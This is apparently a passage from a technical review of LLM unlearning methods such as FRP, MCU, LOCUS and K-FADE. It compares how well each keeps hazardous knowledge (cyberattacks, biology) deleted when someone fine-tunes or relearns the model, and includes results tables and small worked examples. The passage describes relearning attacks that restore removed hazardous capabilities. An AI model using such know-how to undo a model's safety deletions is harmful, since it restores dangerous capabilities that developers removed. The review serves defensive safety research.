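ONPO and COP constrain the developer's own training, but someone else can train the model without the projection. The SB = 0 design is meant to make the deletion survive such training by keeping the suppressing edit orthogonal to the activations of ordinary data. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to individual weights.

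A weight's gradient is proportional to its input, so a weight whose input is zero on all the fine-tuning data has zero gradient, and training does not change it.

For example, a unit with weights (1, 1) outputs 2 on a forbidden input (1, 1) and 1 on an ordinary input (1, 0). Unlearning should bring the forbidden output to 0. Lowering the first weight by 2 does this, but it also changes the ordinary output from 1 to −1. Later training that restores the ordinary output returns the first weight to 1 and the forbidden output to 2. Lowering the second weight by 2 instead leaves the ordinary output at 1, and training on the ordinary input can't move that weight back.

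Both edits move the weights the same distance, but only the second lasts, and its protection has limits. If the ordinary task changes so that the first weight has to rise to 2, the forbidden output rises to 1. If someone trains on the forbidden input, the second weight has a gradient again.

In a real model, nearly every input is active to some degree on both kinds of data. Chen and colleagues therefore look for weights with a high value of

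|Wᵢⱼ| · xⱼᶠ / xⱼʳ,

where xⱼᶠ and xⱼʳ are the typical sizes of input j on the forget set and the retain set. Their method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), ranks the weights using this score and two adjustments, then sets the top few per cent in each row to zero. Since xⱼʳ is rarely zero, later training can still move many of these weights, especially with Adam.

### Retraining after pruning

Chen and colleagues tested FRP on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B. They measured extraction strength, which is 1 minus the share of an answer that the model must be given before it can complete the rest. A value of 0.75 means that a quarter of the answer is enough. After unlearning, they briefly fine-tuned each model on retain data, on the forgotten data, or on both. The table shows averages over three sizes of forget set. The reference model was never trained on the forgotten data. The stronger version of FRP lacks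 the milder version's penalty for pruning weights that matter for retained data.

| Method | Utility after unlearning | Extraction after unlearning | After retain data | After forgotten data | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| RMU | 0.561 | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| Gradient difference | 0.498 | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.264 | 0.441 |
| NPO | 0.487 | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
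| FRP, milder | 0.494 | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.138 | 0.201 |
| FRP, stronger | 0.384 | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.104 |

RMU shows the same weakness as the image classifiers that recovered deleted pictures from retain data alone. The stronger FRP model resisted all three kinds of training, but it had lost more than a third of its utility. The milder FRP model is a fairer comparison with NPO because their utility is similar. It still recovered less than NPO, though its final extraction strength of 0.201 was nearly three times the reference model's.

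Training on retain data alone can be a misleading test. In the 3-billion-weight model, with the largest forget set, RMU's extraction strength rose only from 0.034 to 0.058 after retain training. When the training also included the forgotten data, extraction strength reached 0.810.

Every method became less effective with longer training. The next table shows results for the 1B model, with the largest forget set, over repeated passes through both kinds of data.

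| Passes | Reference | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

The reference column shows how much a model with no earlier knowledge can learn from the forgotten data. It learns a good deal in ten passes, but FRP's score is twice as high. The pruned model had evidently kept much of the information, even though its score before retraining matched that of a model that had never had it.

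TOFU may also make unlearning look more effective than it is, because the models learn its facts through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found signs that such facts are easier to remove. Chen and colleagues therefore also used questions about cyberattacks from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. In Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered accuracy from 44.6% to 27.0%, but retain-only training brought it back to 42.4%. FRP removed less, lowering accuracy to 34.4%, but retain-only training then raised it only to 37.6%. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, FRP's result held after retain-only training, but the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 78.8% to 66.8%.

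These experiments also qualify the earlier finding, from image classifiers, that unlearning methods resist relearning better when they move the weights further. Chen and colleagues scored each unlearned model by how closely its weight changes matched the weights that matter more for forgotten than for retained data. With the FRP models excluded, this score had a rank correlation of −0.74 with the amount recovered, compared with −0.10 for how far the weights moved. They also added random noise to Qwen's weights, moving them almost as far as FRP had. Accuracy on the cyberattack questions barely changed, so retraining had no deletion to undo. The score mainly separates pruning from methods that change all the weights a little, and it ranks those methods only roughly.

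### Unlearning along the minor components

An attacker who has some of the forbidden material can train on it, and the inputs that the material activates then get gradients. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of an unlearning edit survive such training. They recorded activations on the forget set in Llama-3.1-8B, ranked the directions of those activations by variance, and found that a few dominant directions accounted for most of it. Unlearning by gradient ascent changed the activations mainly along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Relearning reversed much less of the change along the weaker directions, called the minor components.

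In a linear approximation, they estimate that relearning reverses a share of about

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

of the change along a direction with variance σ² after T steps, where c is a constant. With c = 0.001, a direction with variance 100 is 99% restored after 50 steps, while one with variance 1 is only 5% restored. The second direction takes 5,000 steps to reach 99%. As with a close paraphrase of a protected prompt, the formula describes a delay. Xiao and colleagues add that gradients along minor components tend to cancel across a batch of examples, so even unlimited training might not rebuild them. No finite experiment can confirm that.

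Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. Its developers combined it with MLP Breaking, which trains certain layers to give outputs orthogonal to their original ones on forget-set text. They also used an existing technique called CIR, which projects dominant components out of the unlearning gradient itself.

In the relearning test, which comes from Deeb and Roger, the model is retrained on four fifths of the forgotten facts and then questioned about the rest. The table gives the percentage of these held-out questions answered correctly before and after retraining. Guessing would score about 25%.

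| Method | Cyberattacks | Hazardous biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| With MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| With CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| With both | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

The last row is one of the strongest relearning results for any orthogonality-based method. The models kept nearly all their general knowledge, with MMLU scores of 63.8% to 64.7% against 65.1% originally, and they scored not far above guessing after retraining on closely related facts. Most of the improvement came from CIR, since MCU alone changed the result by only 1 to 4 points.

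Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between accuracy before and after retraining, which exaggerates what MCU adds. On the cyberattack questions, adding MCU to CIR shrank the gap from 17.0 points to 5.7. Half of that reduction came from higher accuracy before retraining, which rose from 20.2%, a below-chance score, to 25.9%. Adding MCU lowered accuracy after retraining by 5.6 points, which is still worthwhile.

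A control experiment supports their explanation. When they removed 32 random directions instead of the 32 dominant ones, accuracy after retraining on the cyberattack questions was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone. But MCU's results depend on how many directions it removes. On hazardous biology, removing only two directions gave 36.7% accuracy after retraining, worse than not using MCU, while removing between 4 and 32 gave 24% to 26%.

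Chen's and Xiao's groups seem to choose opposite places for the edit. FRP changes weights whose inputs are active on forgotten material, whereas MCU avoids the directions in which that material varies most. An edit lasts where later training has little gradient, so its durability depends on the data used in that training. FRP is meant to withstand training on ordinary data, which don't activate what is peculiar to the forgotten material. MCU is meant to withstand training on related forbidden facts, which mostly activate what the forbidden facts have in common.

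### Projecting the activations themselves

Wu and colleagues tried a more drastic approach to the revival that they had found. Metamorphosis Representation Projection (MRP) inserts a matrix

P = I − QᵀQ

after selected layers, where the rows of Q are orthogonal unit vectors. Multiplying by P deletes an activation's components along those rows. If Q contains only (1, 0), the activations (3, 4) and (5, 4) both become (0, 4), and later layers can't tell them apart. MRP starts with directions that the forget set uses and the retain set doesn't, then trains Q and adds two rows for each new request.

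Wu and colleagues removed knowledge of physics, chemistry, biology and earth science, one subject after another. Their score is the share of accuracy kept on other subjects minus the share kept on the removed ones, so 1 is ideal. MRP scored 0.905 after all four removals. NPO's score fell from 0.982 after the first removal to 0.172 after the fourth.

They deleted questions about how genes produce traits and then trained the models on heredity and biological classification. After five passes, MRP's accuracy on the deleted questions was 38.3%, compared with about 50% for most other methods and about 35% for guessing. Most of the other methods had exceeded 45% after one pass. This test was milder than FRP's hardest one because the training data didn't include the deleted questions.

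Wu and colleagues attribute this resistance to the projection being irreversible. Later layers can't recover what P has deleted from a single activation, but with further training, earlier layers can learn to carry the same information in a direction that P doesn't remove. The unlearning also trains only the inserted matrices and leaves the original weights intact, so anyone who has the model can restore the original by removing those matrices.

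Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, build the projection into the weights. Their method, LOCUS, compares hazardous prompts with harmless ones on the same topic. It swaps activations between the two to find the modules that matter most for hazardous answers, then collects the directions in which the activations differ. After removing the overlap with directions that ordinary tasks use, it multiplies the weights of those modules by

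I − λQQᵀ,

where the columns of Q are the remaining directions and λ sets the strength. Finally it trains the model to forget whatever is left, with each gradient projected away from those of ordinary tasks.

This last stage updates only a selected subset of weights, so the update may no longer be orthogonal to the gradient for ordinary tasks. Suppose that gradient is (2, 1) and the projected gradient is (1, −2), which is orthogonal to it. Freezing the second weight leaves (1, 0), whose dot product with (2, 1) is 2 instead of 0. Das and Roy therefore don't claim that their method is guaranteed to preserve ordinary abilities.

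On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered average accuracy on hazardous biology, cyberattacks and chemistry from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of general ability. Gradient ascent reached 39.8% but kept only 87.4%. In both cases, more than a third of the original advantage over guessing remained before any relearning. The hazardous and ordinary subspaces overlapped by 0.19 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model and subject. They are separate enough to be useful, but forgetting still conflicts somewhat with general ability.

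In the relearning test, Das and Roy started every method at about 40% accuracy and trained on the forbidden subject. All of the methods recovered as training went on. LOCUS had lower accuracy than the fastest-recovering methods at later checkpoints, but its accuracy also rose substantially, and they describe this as "delayed rather than prevented recovery".

### Who can keep the deletion in place

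Anyone who trains a released model can leave out the projection, but the position of an edit is part of the weights they receive, so FRP, MCU and LOCUS can offer some resistance to relearning after release. In the tests that varied the amount of training, more training still recovered more of the removed knowledge.

Some unlearning methods depend even more on who runs the model. Belieni and colleagues describe O³, which leaves the original weights unchanged and puts all the deletions in a separate adapter. A detector sets the adapter's strength for each question. This can work while a provider hosts the model, but the deleted knowledge is still in the original weights and returns in full if somebody runs them without the adapter.

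A provider that controls fine-tuning could keep COP's projection switched on while it trains on a customer's data, much as GuardSpace does with harmful prompts. It would need to keep only the matrix V for each layer, not the forbidden material. For a 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix, even 1,280 stored directions take less space than one gradient. Belieni and colleagues didn't test this. The projection would slow relearning from examples that the stored directions don't cover, but it wouldn't prevent it.

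McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, propose repairing the model after fine-tuning instead. Their method, K-FADE, unlearns with steps of the form

(G + λI)⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient that makes the forbidden text less likely, G measures how sensitive the model's outputs on the retain set are to each direction, and λ is a small constant. If two directions have sensitivities of 99 and 0, with λ = 1 and g = (1, 1), the step is (0.01, 1). K-FADE therefore works like a soft projection that nearly stops movement in directions important to retained behaviour.

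In Zephyr-7B, K-FADE reduced accuracy on hazardous biology from 64.3% to 30.1% and on cyberattacks from 44.7% to 27.7%, while MMLU fell by 1.2 points. It changed the model's outputs on ordinary instructions a little over half as much as RMU did. Fine-tuning on various datasets still weakened the deletion, despite its careful placement.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the provider store the weight change from unlearning and add it to the fine-tuned model:

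fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights).

Applying K-FADE's stored change to a model takes one addition per weight and needs no forbidden data. The stored change reportedly often worked on fine-tuned models and consistently produced better unlearning than stored changes from other methods.

The repair suits accidental relearning better than deliberate attacks. In the two-weight example, the stored change lowers the output on the forbidden input by 2. If a customer's data have raised that output from 2 to 4, adding the change only brings it back to 2, its level before any unlearning. The provider would have to test the repaired model on forbidden questions and, if it fails, repeat the unlearning or decline to host it. A developer that has released its weights cannot do this for copies that other people train.
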